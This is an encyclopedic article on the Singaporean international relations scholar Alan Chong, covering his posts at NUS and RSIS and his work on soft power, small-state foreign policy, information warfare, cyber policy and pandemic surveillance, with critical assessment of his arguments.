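# Alan Chong Chia Siong: career and work on soft power, information and Asian security

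## Education, government service and academic posts

Alan Chong Chia Siong is a Singaporean scholar of international relations. He is a Senior Fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, where he works in the Centre for Multilateralism Studies. He writes mainly about soft power, international communication, and the foreign and security policies of Southeast Asian states. Chong is his family name, and he publishes as Alan Chong. He is a different person from Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore who also comments on Asian diplomacy.

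International relations is the academic study of dealings across state borders, including war, diplomacy, trade, international law and the work of bodies such as the United Nations. Governments were long its main subject, but many scholars now give as much attention to non-state actors, which are non-governmental bodies that act across borders, such as campaign groups, churches, companies or armed movements. Chong has written about both governments and non-state actors.

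The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term soft power in 1990 while arguing that the United States was not in decline. Soft power is the ability to get outcomes by attraction, whereas the power to command works through threats and payments. Other countries go along with a state because they admire its culture, share its ideals or accept the institutions it has built. Nye's main example was a superpower, but in his doctoral thesis, *Foreign policy in global information space Actualising soft power*, Chong (2002) kept the definition almost unchanged and applied it to Singapore and Chile.

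Multilateralism is cooperation among three or more states through shared rules or institutions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a global example, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which recurs in Chong's commentary, is a regional one. Small states tend to favour multilateralism because a large neighbour is less constrained when it deals with them one at a time.

### Degrees and first posts

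Chong holds a BA and an honours degree in social sciences from the National University of Singapore (NUS), and an MSc and a PhD from the London School of Economics (LSE), according to RSIS's *Centre Staff* page. He received his PhD in 2002, when he had been working in Singapore for eight years.

Chong started in government, working as a research officer at the Ministry of Defence in 1994 and 1995 and then as research assistant to Lee Kuan Yew from 1995 to 1998, according to his RSIS staff profile, *Dr Alan Chong*. Lee was prime minister from 1959 to 1990 and then stayed in the cabinet as Senior Minister. The profile lists only job titles and years for this period, with no details of Chong's research.

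He became a senior tutor in the NUS political science department in 1996, two years before he left Lee's staff, and held that post until 2002. He was promoted to assistant professor in the year he received his doctorate and stayed in the department until 2009.

Chong later wrote about Lee, his former employer, as a scholar. RSIS lists a 2006 article on the foreign policy thought of Lee and three other Singaporean figures, and a 2008 article that compares Lee's ideas on democracy with those of the Filipino writer José Rizal and Indonesia's first president, Sukarno. Chong also wrote a commentary on Lee's foreign policy from 25 March 2015, two days after Lee died, with "A Productive Iconoclasm" in its title. He had seen Lee's office from the inside, as few outside scholars have, but that is also a reason for some caution where he judges Lee favourably.

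### RSIS and the Centre for Multilateralism Studies

RSIS is a graduate school and think tank within Nanyang Technological University (NTU). It began as the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies, which opened on 1 July 1996 according to *RSIS at 20* (Desker and Chong, 2022), a chapter on the school's place between policy and scholarship. The library record lists Barry Desker as main author and Chong as the other name. In 2007 the institute became RSIS, named after S. Rajaratnam, Singapore's first foreign minister and one of the four thinkers in Chong's 2006 article.

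According to RSIS's *A Review of 2025*, the school has five research centres and three research programmes, covering subjects from terrorism to relations between religions. The original institute is now one of the five centres. The school offers master's degrees in strategic studies, international relations, international political economy and Asian studies, and a doctorate. In the 2024–2025 academic year, 160 students took master's degrees and eight took doctorates.

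The school is close to the Singapore government. Tony Tan, then deputy prime minister and minister for defence, spoke at its launch in 1996 and now chairs its board of governors, which sets research objectives and approves budgets. The board also includes the permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) of the defence, foreign and home affairs ministries, as well as academics from Britain and the United States. In September 2026 the defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, argued in the school's thirtieth-anniversary lecture that it had to keep reinventing itself to stay relevant, as CNA's *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation amid geopolitical tensions* (2026) reported. Scholars at RSIS therefore write with policymakers among their expected readers, though this doesn't show that officials steer what a given scholar writes, and RSIS prints a notice with its essays that the views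 are the authors' own. In keeping with this readership, Chong's publications include 34 short pieces in the school's commentary series, from January 2010 to June 2025, as well as journal articles.

The Centre for Multilateralism Studies dates from 2011. One strand of its work covers trade agreements and financial cooperation in Asia. The other, on diplomacy and security, follows intergovernmental forums such as the East Asia Summit, as well as the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting of defence ministers and experts in Singapore.

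### Titles at RSIS

Chong most likely joined RSIS in 2009 or the first weeks of 2010, though his profile has no starting date. His NUS post ended in 2009, and his first RSIS commentary, on what small states could learn from the Haiti earthquake, came out on 21 January 2010. An affiliation with a military academy linked to NTU also began in 2010.

Chong led the Centre for Multilateralism Studies at RSIS, first as acting head and then as head, though the month of each appointment is unclear. The school's annual review for 2019 (RSIS, 2020) gives his title as Associate Professor and Acting Head in the caption to a photograph of him speaking at a workshop on economic security on 22 April 2019. By November 2021 he was Associate Professor and Head, according to the staff list in the 2021 review (RSIS, 2022), which includes him in the school's management and names Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit as his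 deputy.

The centre's activities in 2019 give some idea of the job. With the WTO, it ran its tenth annual trade workshop for members of parliament, which 51 legislators from 22 economies attended. It taught Mongolian officials how to negotiate trade agreements, held a trade policy forum with support from the governments of Singapore, New Zealand and Australia, and ran four seminars on what ASEAN membership had meant for Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam. Much of this work concerned economics rather than soft power. Chong had already published on Singapore's political economy in 2007, and in 2022 he wrote the introduction to a set of articles on economic security in Southeast Asia, the theme of the 2019 workshop.

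Chong's headship ended within a year of that staff list. RSIS's *Lawrence Wong Not Being A Unanimous Pick for Top Job* (2022), a notice dated 18 April that the newspaper TODAY had quoted him on Singapore's choice of its next leader, still describes him as an Associate Professor at the centre. It doesn't mention the headship, but it is only two lines long, so the omission proves little. By 13 October both titles had changed. RSIS and Asian Vision Institute's *RSIS-AVI Workshop on "Great Power Competition"* (2022), the programme for a workshop with a Cambodian think tank, lists Pitakdumrongkit as head of the centre and Chong, who moderated one of the discussions, as Senior Fellow. The present head is Joel Ng, who works on regional organisations and wrote a commentary with Chong in 2019 on the death of Robert Mugabe, the former president of Zimbabwe.

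The reason Chong's title changed from Associate Professor to Senior Fellow can only be inferred. RSIS manages the careers of its teaching faculty and its "think tank track" researchers separately, and the new title would fit a move from the first group to the second. The change does not necessarily mean a lower rank, since Ng is also a Senior Fellow. Chong's profile with the newer title still lists courses.

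### Teaching

Chong has taught three postgraduate courses: Foreign Policy Analysis, Global Governance and International Politics of Communication. Foreign Policy Analysis is an established branch of international relations that studies how leaders, ministries and public opinion produce a government's decisions, while other approaches treat the state as a single actor. Global Governance covers how states and other bodies make and keep common rules without a world government to enforce them. International Politics of Communication is closest to Chong's research and shares its title with the book he published in 2025. He was already working on that manuscript in October 2022, according to his biography in the RSIS and Asian Vision Institute programme. The profile does not list the years in which he taught the courses.

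The roles RSIS lists for him outside the school include affiliated faculty member at the SAF-NTU Academy from 2010, occasional lecturer at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich from 2012, and external examiner for UNISIM's political science department from 2013. The academy is a joint venture in officer education between NTU and the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF). An external examiner checks another university's marking and standards.

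All three entries run to "Present", but that is weak evidence that Chong still holds the roles. UNISIM became the Singapore University of Social Sciences in 2017, so its entry looks at least nine years old, and the same profile still lists publications from 2014 as "forthcoming". A cautious reading is that Chong took up these roles in the years given and held them into the mid-2010s. RSIS still works with the academy on courses for officers, and in 2025 it added one on land warfare at the armed forces' staff college, but this does not show whether Chong teaches on any of them today.

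### The discipline in Southeast Asia

Near the end of his time at NUS, Chong co-wrote two articles on the teaching of international relations, both published in the same 2009 issue of *International Relations of the Asia-Pacific*. He wrote the introduction, on Southeast Asia as a whole, with the political scientist Natasha Hamilton-Hart, and the article on Singapore with Tan See Seng, who was a professor at RSIS until 2021.

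The regional article's title, "Historical Memory, Academic Context, and Politics", links the teaching of the subject to a country's history and its current government. The Singapore article covers 1956 to 2008, beginning nine years before independence. Its subtitle, "From Supporting Development to Global City Aspirations?", suggests that the purpose of teaching the subject shifted along with the state's idea of what Singapore is for, though the question mark leaves some doubt about how complete the shift was.

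For most of his career, Chong has pursued the idea that the study of international relations is shaped by where people teach it. If so, theories written in the United States and Europe also reflect their origins, and Southeast Asia may have materials for its own. Amitav Acharya and Barry Buzan included his 2007 article on Southeast Asian theory in their collection *Non-Western International Relations Theory*. In 2012 he read the *Sejarah Melayu*, a Malay court chronicle, as a guide to relations between peoples before the modern state. Ten years later he had several projects under way on what he called "Asian international theory".

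Chong's reasoning can also be applied to his own work. If politics shapes what Singapore's universities teach about the world, it presumably shapes what their scholars write too. Chong came to the subject after working in the defence ministry and the Senior Minister's office, and he has never been a distant observer of Singapore's foreign policy, the first thing he tried to explain with soft power.

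## Soft power and small-state foreign policy, 1998 to 2010

Chong revised his doctoral thesis and published it as a book in 2007. He starts from a practical problem for foreign ministries. Foreign policy presupposes a border between a government's own citizens and foreigners, and in the 1990s that line became harder to draw. For example, campaigners in London could affect what happened to a former ruler of Chile, and ministers in Singapore could argue with American readers about crime in American cities.

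### The argument of the thesis

Chong calls the trend "information globalization" and attributes it to communication technology, global capitalism and unsettled politics after the Cold War. Together these opened what he calls global information space, a public arena in which ideas cross borders and compete for people's loyalty. He sees this as a threat to the nation-state, because a state depends on its citizens' sense of belonging, which outsiders can now influence without military force.

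Chong defines information as a "socially patterned relationship of events and symbols" that can move people to political action or give them an identity or a community. A death toll on its own would hardly count, but it becomes information in this sense when people connect it with, say, photographs of the missing and start to march. The definition lets Chong treat ideas as something a foreign ministry can attack or defend, since they have effects. However, an observer can often tell only afterwards whether a message could have such effects.

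Chong then asks how a government can use soft power to defend or promote a statist community, meaning a political community organised around and loyal to a nation-state. He also asks whether non-state actors weaken that community when they use soft power.

Chong argues that governments can use soft power through what he calls Leadership. A government first develops a communitarian account of how people should live together, one that stresses the needs of the group and not only the rights of the individual. It shows at home that the account works, then offers it to foreigners as something worth copying. Chong divides Leadership into "Inside-Out", in which a government carries a domestic success abroad, and "Outside-In", in which it uses its record at home to join an argument already going on abroad. The need for proof at home rules out mere advertising, but it also favours governments with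 a good economic record, because growth is the easiest proof to show.

Chong identifies three ways non-state actors can use soft power against a government: the "Intermestic Correlation of Forces", "Socialisation" and the "Demonstration of Ideas". "Intermestic" describes matters that are both international and domestic, and "correlation of forces" was a Soviet expression for the overall balance between two sides, including political support. Together the terms suggest groups inside and outside a country who jointly outweigh its government on some issue. "Socialisation", in international relations, normally means the process by which a state learns the rules of a wider society until it follows them as a matter of course. The "Demonstration of Ideas" presumably happens when people see an idea succeed elsewhere and want it in their own country. Chong argues that a government can keep its foreign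 policy relevant if it learns to accommodate outsiders who care about the welfare of people inside its borders.

Chong's confidence in the state sets him apart from some of the writers he was reading. In *The post-international challenge to foreign policy*, a review of five books on globalisation, Chong (2002) agreed that governments had lost their monopoly on dealings across borders. States have the legal right to use force, while their rivals have "ideas, exposé, grit and volunteers". But he complained that none of the books dealt with the practical side of making states obsolete. Richard Falk, an American scholar, wanted "compassionate states" to join forces with progressive movements. Chong asked how a state could run any welfare policy if it could no longer say who was foreign. The thesis is in part an attempt to find a role for foreign ministries now that they have competitors.

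### Singapore and the Asian values debate

Chong wrote about the Singaporean case in a 2004 article in *The Pacific Review* and in his book *Foreign policy in global information space* (2007), which covers it from 1992 to 2000. In those years Singapore's leaders and diplomats told Western governments, editors and academics that an Asian society could be modern and well run without copying Western liberal democracy. They had laid the groundwork at home in 1991, when the government adopted a set of "Shared Values", the first of which put nation before community and society above self.

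*The Democracy Debate*, a study of the Asian challenge to liberal democracy, includes statements by Singapore's leaders. George Yeo, then minister for information and the arts, warned that "democracies which see only rights without obligations would eventually destroy themselves". Goh Chok Tong, the prime minister, described the ideal leader as a *junzi*, a Confucian gentleman. Lee Kuan Yew, whose staff Chong joined a year later, made a similar case to American readers in a 1994 interview with *Foreign Affairs*.

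The campaign found an audience. In 1994 a Singapore court sentenced an American teenager, Michael Fay, to six strokes of the cane for vandalism, and President Bill Clinton asked for clemency. Singapore reduced the sentence to four strokes and carried it out, and many Americans worried about crime at home wrote in to support it. Western intellectuals also paid attention. According to *The Democracy Debate*, even Francis Fukuyama, who had argued in 1989 that liberal democracy had no serious rival left, came to accept that Asia's mix of liberal economics and paternalistic rule might be one. But the passage the study cites dates from 1992, when the campaign was only beginning, so Asia's growth is a likelier reason for his change of mind than anything Singapore's ministers had said.

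A financial crisis began in Thailand in July 1997 and spread across the region. Close ties between officials and business, which admirers had counted among Asia's strengths, now looked like cronyism. Singapore came through better than most of its neighbours, but the talk of Asian values faded. A later essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, discussed whether those values were making a comeback, and linked this to a call for Asians to run Asia's affairs, made by China's president, Xi Jinping, in a 2014 speech. If the appeal of Asian values fell with Asian economies and recovered as China grew richer, the ideas alone are unlikely to explain it.

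It is also debatable how Asian the values were. The same essay quotes the scholar Daniel Vukovich, who thought the debate mostly a Singaporean creation and "more a sustained media event than a significant cultural marker". Chong could accept much of that, since one would expect a small state to produce a media event in global information space. *Values and Governance Issues in the Foreign Policy of Singapore* (Sebastian, 1999) is more awkward for him because it describes a country that had to manufacture its political culture from scratch. Leadership depends on ideas with a proven record at home, but Singapore's government had shaped the society that was supposed to have proved the ideas it exported.

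The campaign was arguably successful as a defence, since Singapore kept its system and made its critics argue for theirs. It was less successful at getting others to copy that system, at least in the West, where no government adopted it. Chong's 2004 article has a suitably modest subtitle, "Reflections on an Experiment in Soft Power".

### Chile and the Pinochet case

In Chile the pressure came from abroad. General Augusto Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973 and ruled until 1990, and his security forces killed or abducted more than 3,000 people. By 1998 he was a senator for life, with immunity from prosecution at home. On 16 October that year British police arrested him in a London clinic at the request of the Spanish judge Baltasar Garzón.

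Exiles, victims' relatives and groups such as Amnesty International had for years wanted Pinochet put on trial. They told judges, ministers and the public in Britain and Spain that torture concerns everyone, so national borders should not protect a former head of state from trial. Chile's elected government told London and Madrid that Chile was a sovereign state and that its own courts should deal with Pinochet. Its foreign minister, José Miguel Insulza, made this argument even though he had spent years in exile from the dictatorship.

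In March 1999 the law lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Pinochet could face extradition, though only for torture committed after late 1988. Jack Straw, the home secretary, released him on health grounds a year later and he flew home. In August 2000 Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity. He died in 2006 without having been convicted.

Chong's three processes fit these events fairly well if the labels are taken at face value. Chilean victims who had failed to get justice at home found allies in Europe with access to courts and newspapers, and together they had more influence than the Chilean government, which wanted Pinochet, then a senator, returned. Chilean officials had to argue in the language of human rights, promising that Chile could hold its own trial, which looks like socialisation. The London ruling then gave lawyers elsewhere an example to follow. The outcome also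 fits what Chong expected of governments, since Chile got Pinochet back but had made a promise that was awkward to abandon.

It would not be safe to conclude that foreign campaigners changed Chile by themselves.

The Chilean judge Juan Guzmán had opened an investigation of Pinochet in January 1998, nine months before the arrest. The arrest raises a problem of definition, because soft power works by attraction, while arresting a man in hospital and ordering his extradition are coercion. Campaigners persuaded officials, who then used the ordinary force of the state. Chong's word "exposé" raises the same problem, since a government that changes course out of shame is not necessarily attracted to anything. He could reply that shame works only where people already admire the standard a government has broken. That would save the argument, but it would stretch the term "soft power" to cover much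 of what others would call pressure.

### Rethinking the small state

Chong's objection to the usual account of Singapore predates the thesis. His publications at RSIS include a 1998 article on Singapore's foreign policy subtitled "Limitations of the Small State Approach". Under that approach, a state with few people and little land is vulnerable, so it devotes its diplomacy to survival. Chong (2020) restated his objection in *Comparing foreign policy and development in Malta and Singapore after 1964*, arguing that a policy of survival implies a state has reached its limits and can achieve nothing further. He prefers to ask how a small state thrives by making itself useful or even indispensable to others, and he adds that it may fail altogether.

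The survival account rests on realism, the theory that states put their own power and security first because no higher authority will protect them. In a 2006 article, Chong called Singapore's foreign policy beliefs "abridged realism". He drew on the thought of S. Rajaratnam, Lee Kuan Yew and two diplomats, Tommy Koh and Kishore Mahbubani, and wrote of "pragmatic and liberal prefixes" to their realism. They accepted that the world is dangerous but left room for cooperation, law and trade. *Singapore's Foreign Policy Beliefs and the Framing of Realist Strategy* (2004), a conference paper that looks like an early version of the article, explains that the label needed changing because the assumption that Singapore was simply realist had discouraged research into its "somewhat chameleon-like" changes since the Cold War.

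Singapore's leaders describe themselves similarly. Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, called the country's foreign policy a balance between realism and idealism in a 2015 speech, *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the 8th S Rajaratnam Lecture*. The weakness of abridged realism is that it fits almost anything Singapore does. In an exchange on IPS Commons, a Singaporean policy site, one contributor rejected the view that Singapore had condemned Russia over Ukraine out of national interest and not principle. He pointed out that it had also condemned Vietnam over Cambodia in 1978, the Soviet Union over Afghanistan in 1979 and the United States over Grenada in 1983. Yet he also called this realism, because the United Nations Charter protects Singapore. Abridged realism describes that mixture well, but it is little help in predicting whether Singapore will follow interest or principle when the two conflict.

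Chong returned to soft power in *Small state soft power strategies* (2010), with the broader claim that it gives small states virtual enlargement, his term for influence beyond their material size. They can draw on their political economy, a reputation for good government and mediation in other countries' disputes. His cases were Singapore and the Vatican City State. The article appeared alongside an introduction on the power of small states that he wrote with Matthias Maass.

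The Vatican is a clever choice because it has less than half a square kilometre of land and almost no army, so nobody can attribute its influence to force. In the 1980s, for example, papal mediation helped Chile and Argentina settle a border dispute that had nearly led to war. But the pope also leads a church, a non-state actor with more than a billion members and with clergy and schools in most countries. Few other small states have such an institution. The case therefore shows that a state can have influence without much territory, but not that an ordinary small state could gain it in the same way.

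*Singapore's Survival and Its China Challenge*, a 2017 article in the journal *Security Challenges*, uses Chong's phrase "instruments for virtual enlargement". It lists soft power among the ways a small state can improve its chances of survival, although Chong himself has criticized survival as a goal.

Enlargement also carries risks. In a later essay, *Smart City, Small State*, Chong noted that a service economy ties Singapore to the global economy and exposes it to the downsides. In the Malta article he made a related point about loyalty. Singapore recognises Chinese, Malay and Indian identities as parts of a multiracial nation. These identities help it trade with Asia but leave it open to propaganda from the "mother countries", so Singapore, his example of a state that uses soft power, could also be a target of it. He calls the resulting security problems intermestic.

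### Attraction, wealth and the limits of two cases

Critics of soft power doubt that attraction does much without money or force behind it. A ranking that Tommy Koh discussed in Tatler Asia's *What makes a country truly influential* doesn't settle the question. The 2019 edition, by the consultancy Portland, put Ireland 20th and Singapore 21st, while China came 27th and India missed the top 30, so population isn't decisive. But the small countries Koh lists, from Sweden to Singapore, are all rich, and he names prosperity among the things that make a country attractive. A ranking that counts wealth as part of attraction can't show that attraction works without it.

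Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat who had defended Asian positions on human rights in the 1990s, raises a different objection in GovInsider's *Is soft power enough for Singapore?*, that a country can attract and repel at the same time. People may admire China's economic success without wanting its political system, and many governments want money from its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, without trusting China. He thinks soft power has worked for Singapore where interests as well as values were aligned. This is a serious problem for the Leadership model, which depends on admiration leading to imitation or at least goodwill. If shared interests must also be present, they may explain most of the effect attributed to admiration.

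Nye answers the point about wealth by saying that hard and soft power differ in how a state gets its way, and that one resource can serve both. A rich country can pay others or threaten them with sanctions, but its prosperity may also make them want to imitate it. This distinction clarifies the definition but makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a researcher has to find out why each foreign government went along. Lily Kong, the president of Singapore Management University, offers another defence of soft power in SMU's *Asia's future will be won soft power not force* (2026). She grants that force is needed to deter aggression and may prevent defeat, but argues that it rarely produces legitimacy. Her argument is plausible, and it makes soft power more a complement to hard power than a substitute for it.

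Chong's two original cases can't show that soft power had an effect. In an endorsement for Chong's book, Brian White, a professor of international relations, praised the choice of cases as a "relevant testing empirical domain". Chong describes them more accurately in his thesis as "analytical illustrations". Each case illustrates one half of his argument, and he chose neither as an example of soft power failing. Showing an effect would require knowing what foreign audiences thought before and after a campaign, and how a similar state fared without one.

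The Malta article comes closer to such a comparison. Chong admits that pairing small states from different regions is "fraught" with difficulties, but defends it by arguing that every small state is both unique and comparable with others. Malta and Singapore were both British naval bases, became independent within a year of each other and made a living from their harbours. Yet he finds Singapore influential behind the scenes in Asian security and Malta more of a diplomatic bystander. Their shared colonial past can't explain that difference. Ideas and reputation may have played a part, but Singapore also had about thirteen times as many people and a port company with terminals in 26 countries.

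## Information warfare and the politics of communication, 2010 to 2025

In his work on soft power, Chong mainly studied how governments can win people over with ideas. From about 2010 he wrote more about hostile or secretive uses of information, such as leaks, hacking, propaganda and surveillance. Chong's biography for *State, Society and Information Technology in Asia*, a collection he edited with Yahya in the mid-2010s, calls cyber security a "fledgling interest". RSIS now lists it among his areas of expertise.

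### The case for an Asian view

Information warfare is the use of information and information systems as weapons or targets in conflict. It can mean jamming a radar, breaking into a computer network or persuading enemy soldiers to surrender. The idea became popular in the United States after the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces with satellites and guided weapons beat a large Iraqi army in weeks. Many strategists concluded that information technology had changed war.

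In *Information Warfare?*, published online in May 2013 and in print the next year, Chong (2013) found the reasons for claiming a revolution "rather weak". He argued that non-Western strategists had long treated information as one part of a wider strategy. He sketched a possible "generic" Asian approach and preferred to call it information operations, a broader term that covers peacetime as well as war. He based the approach on Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese author of *The Art of War*, Mao Zedong, and Vo Nguyen Giap, the Vietnamese general who defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

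According to *Information Warfare?*, the Asian approach, unlike the American one, does not distinguish between wartime and peacetime uses of information. Sun Tzu, Mao and Giap suit this argument. Sun Tzu thought the best general wins without fighting, through spies and deception, so much of the work comes before a war starts. Mao's guerrillas depended on villagers for food and shelter, so political persuasion had to begin before the fighting and continue throughout it. Giap's side lost heavily in the Tet offensive of 1968, but the scale of the attacks persuaded many Americans that the war was going badly for them.

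Chong also argued that an Asian approach would not treat liberal democracy as a source of information superiority, the military term for having better information than an enemy and being able to use it. The Americans Joseph Nye and Admiral William Owens had linked the two in 1996, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that America's lead in information would strengthen the appeal of its democracy and free markets. Mao and Giap, by contrast, mobilised opinion through communist parties that allowed no rivals.

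The contrast between war and peace is weaker than it looks. In 1998, American joint doctrine used "information operations" for activities in both peace and war, and kept "information warfare" for times of crisis or conflict. The Pentagon dropped "information warfare" from that doctrine in 2006, seven years before Chong recommended the broader term. Singapore's Total Defence policy, which has asked civilians since 1984 to prepare psychologically and economically for a crisis, does blur war and peace, but its planners borrowed the idea from Sweden and Switzerland. The contrast over democracy is stronger, though it may describe authoritarian governments more than Asian ones, since the Soviet Union also thought it could win arguments without liberal democracy.

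Three strategists are also a small sample from which to generalise about Asia. Two were Chinese, the third learned from Mao, and none came from India, Japan or maritime Southeast Asia. Chong could have drawn on other material, such as the *Sejarah Melayu*, on which he had published an article a year earlier.

The article doesn't seem to have drawn a direct reply in print, but earlier research bears on it. Yin and Taylor (2008), in *Information Operations from an Asian Perspective*, compared what governments in China, Taiwan, Thailand and Japan did, from propaganda and public diplomacy to electronic warfare. They looked for differences from Western models in concepts, organisation and application. Comparing practices is a better way to find out whether Asian governments share an approach. Japan and Taiwan are democracies that rely heavily on the United States for their security, so the approach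 Chong draws from Mao and Giap may not fit them.

The evidence for China is better. In *Asymmetric War?*, Wang and Stamper found Chinese strategists applying Sun Tzu and Mao's "people's war" to information warfare, which they hoped would let a weaker side surprise a stronger but vulnerable one. But some of the same strategists thought information warfare was crucial to a revolution in military affairs. Chong associates belief in this revolution with Western writers, but people who knew Sun Tzu and Mao well evidently held it too.

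### Cyber conflict and Singapore

Chong had been uneasy about the word "warfare" for some time. In RSIS's *Framing Cyber Warfare* (2011), he and his colleague Nah Liang Tuang discussed reports that hackers in China had broken into Gmail accounts, which the American government had suggested might be an act of war. Chong and Nah thought a military response could be disproportionate, since it was unclear whether the hackers had provable links to the Chinese government.

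Chong and Nah set two conditions for calling a cyber attack an act of war. The victim must be able to identify the source, and must judge that the attack has paralysed national life on the scale of Pearl Harbor. The 2007 cyber attack on Estonia would fail the first condition, because it came through servers in Russia but nobody could prove that the Russian government was behind it. Pearl Harbor is an odd standard for paralysis, though. The Japanese attack crippled much of a fleet and killed more than 2,000 people, and it was considered an act of war even though it didn't paralyse the United States. Read literally, the second condition would set a higher threshold for cyber attacks than for bombing raids.

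Chong and Nah also argued that the military categories of offence and defence do not suit the internet well, since companies there depend on one another's software. They borrowed the American analyst Martin Libicki's idea of friendly "conquest", in which a firm gains ground online by offering a service that others come to need. They recommended using monitoring, prosecution and cooperation through Interpol against criminals, and threatening hostile states with a suspension of online trade. China and Iran had cut off parts of their networks from the wider internet, but Singapore could not do the same without harming its ports, airports and businesses. They preferred a policy of "respond and recover", which a Singaporean agency was already promoting among companies. It meant constant monitoring and early detection, without threats of retaliation.

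Chong and Nah took their main figure for the size of the problem, that 67% of companies in Singapore had suffered cyber attacks between 2009 and 2010, from Symantec, which sold security software. Later events gave better evidence. In 2018 hackers stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a group of public hospitals. The attack was serious but did not come close to paralysing the country, and Singapore did not treat it as war. In 2022, however, the armed forces set up a Digital and Intelligence Service alongside the army, navy and air force, adopting part of the military approach that Chong and Nah had wanted to avoid.

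Chong dealt with the same problem at more length in *Singapore's Encounter with Information Warfare* (2012), a chapter in a book on cyber conflict. He chose the word "encounter" because he thought the threat had come from outside, through the openness that made Singapore rich. The same networks carry what he calls "good globalization", which brings prosperity, and "negative globalization", which causes damage, so a government can't easily block one and keep the other.

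Chong thought that legal penalties and policing, the standard tools of an authoritarian state, could not deal effectively with informational threats. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 commentary, which relied largely on the police, unless he was thinking more of propaganda than of hacking. Singapore's government has since shown more faith in the law than he did. A 2019 act lets ministers order corrections to online falsehoods, and a 2021 act targets foreign interference in politics.

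*Singapore's Encounter with Information Warfare* also describes the official response as tentative and similar to those of other governments. If so, Singapore's experience in 2012 gives little support to the distinctive Asian approach that Chong proposed a year later. He could reply that an old strategic tradition need not shape the use of a new technology from the start, but he would then need to show that the tradition still guides what Asian officials do.

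### WikiLeaks and the North Korean launch

On 28 November 2010 the website WikiLeaks began to publish what it said were 251,287 American embassy cables. Five days later, in RSIS's *The Real Lesson of Wikileaks* (2010), Chong defended the secrecy of diplomacy. He argued that diplomacy has a public channel, where governments strike poses and seek sympathy, and a private one, where they can voice doubts and prejudices, hear the other side's, and then bargain over what they really want. He credited this combination with the arms control treaties of the Cold War and successful rounds of world trade talks. A rude remark about a foreign president may be meant to let off steam or push an ally into action, so readers of a leaked cable can easily misjudge it.

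Chong thought secrecy especially useful in Asia, where many states had become independent only after 1945 and were new to dealing with one another. He argued that it had helped ASEAN to form, and later to admit its former Cold War adversaries, by keeping public anger out of negotiations. He expected sceptics to say that Asian governments like secrecy because few of them are liberal democracies, and replied that this overlooks its constructive role. But a government may use secrecy both to keep the peace with its neighbours and to avoid questions at home. The commentary gives only successful examples, with no case in which secrecy protected a bad policy.

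His position was close to the Singapore government's. Three days earlier, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2010) had expressed "deep concerns" in *MFA Spokesman's Comments on WikiLeaks Release of US Cables* and said it was critical to protect diplomatic confidentiality. Singapore had reason for concern because the cables included blunt private remarks about North Korea's leaders by Lee Kuan Yew, Chong's former employer.

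Chong used North Korea as an example of the public channel. In April 2012 it invited foreign journalists to watch preparations for a satellite launch, which the United States regarded as a banned missile test. The journalists travelled five hours by special train from Pyongyang to the launch site at Tongchang-ri, where they could visit the control centre and photograph a satellite about the size of a school desk. The rocket failed, and the government acknowledged the failure.

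In *Pyongyang's Information Age Missile Diplomacy* (2012), published by RSIS, Nah and Chong argued that American officials had dismissed the tour too quickly. The new leader, Kim Jong Un, had to prove himself at home, and a rocket served that purpose even if it failed. The tour was for foreigners, and they thought it showed that the government cared about its image abroad. They thought it might be a "hint of an olive branch". They knew that a military parade the following Sunday had displayed a new missile with a range of 6,000 kilometres, but noted that Maoist China and the Soviet Union in Mikhail Gorbachev's early years had also kept up fierce propaganda while relations improved behind the scenes.

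Their claims about image were better supported than their claims about policy, because a train ride for reporters costs little and commits a government to nothing. North Korea put a satellite into orbit that December and tested a nuclear device two months later. Kim did turn to diplomacy in 2018, when Chong wrote about the summit between Kim and Donald Trump, but by then North Korea had tested a missile that could probably reach the American mainland.

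### Surveillance during the pandemic

Ten years after the WikiLeaks commentary, in which he worried about outsiders learning too much about governments, Chong was concerned that governments were learning too much about their citizens. *Hyper-Surveillance Under COVID-19* (Nair and Chong 2020) starts from the argument, associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault, that modern medicine cannot work without surveillance. In this account, doctors watch patients, who gradually learn to behave as the authorities intend.

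Tamara Nair and Chong accepted the need for contact tracing, in which health workers find and warn people who have been near an infected person, but objected that phone tracking had spread with little debate. A research firm had counted new digital tracking measures in 19 countries within three months, and frightened citizens were giving up liberties they would normally defend. Governments had explained why they needed the data but had no explicit plan to stop collecting it after the pandemic. Nair and Chong said Australia might be an exception if it kept to the legal limits on its app. They also wrote about "affectionate surveillance", such as video calls between quarantined patients and their families, though the term is slightly confusing because relatives have no power to prosecute.

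Nair and Chong named Singapore only as one of several countries that tracked people digitally, but their warning that officials would find other uses for the data came true there within six months. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could use data from TraceTogether, the national tracing programme, in criminal investigations, as the blog post *COVID-19, Contact Tracing, and Population Health* (2021) recounts. Many users had believed that the data would be used only to trace infections. After public criticism, parliament limited police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. The government later shut the programme down and deleted the data, apart from some it kept for a murder case. Nair and Chong had been too pessimistic, at least in Singapore's case, about the chances of ending the system.

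### Air attack as an information operation

Chong uses the term "information operation" most broadly in "Seeing like airpower", a 2025 article written with Wu Shang-Su for *Comparative Strategy*. Its subtitle, "Air-delivered attack as an information operation", presents bombing as a form of communication. The main title seems to echo *Seeing Like a State*, James C. Scott's book on how officials simplify a society to manage it. A pilot or planner who sees a country from above as a set of targets arguably simplifies it too.

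The American air raid on Tokyo in April 1942 illustrates how an attack can matter more for its psychological effect than for its physical damage. Sixteen bombers did little damage to Tokyo and other cities, but they raised morale in the United States and embarrassed the Japanese commanders responsible for defending the home islands. This idea also fits the broad definition of information in Chong's thesis.

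The limits of information warfare are hard to define because people can infer a message from almost any use of force. It would be difficult to restrict the term to attacks whose planners chose the target for its effect on an audience, since planners rarely publish their reasons and the audience may draw a different lesson from the one intended. Germany bombed British cities in 1940 and 1941 partly to break civilian morale, but largely failed to break it.

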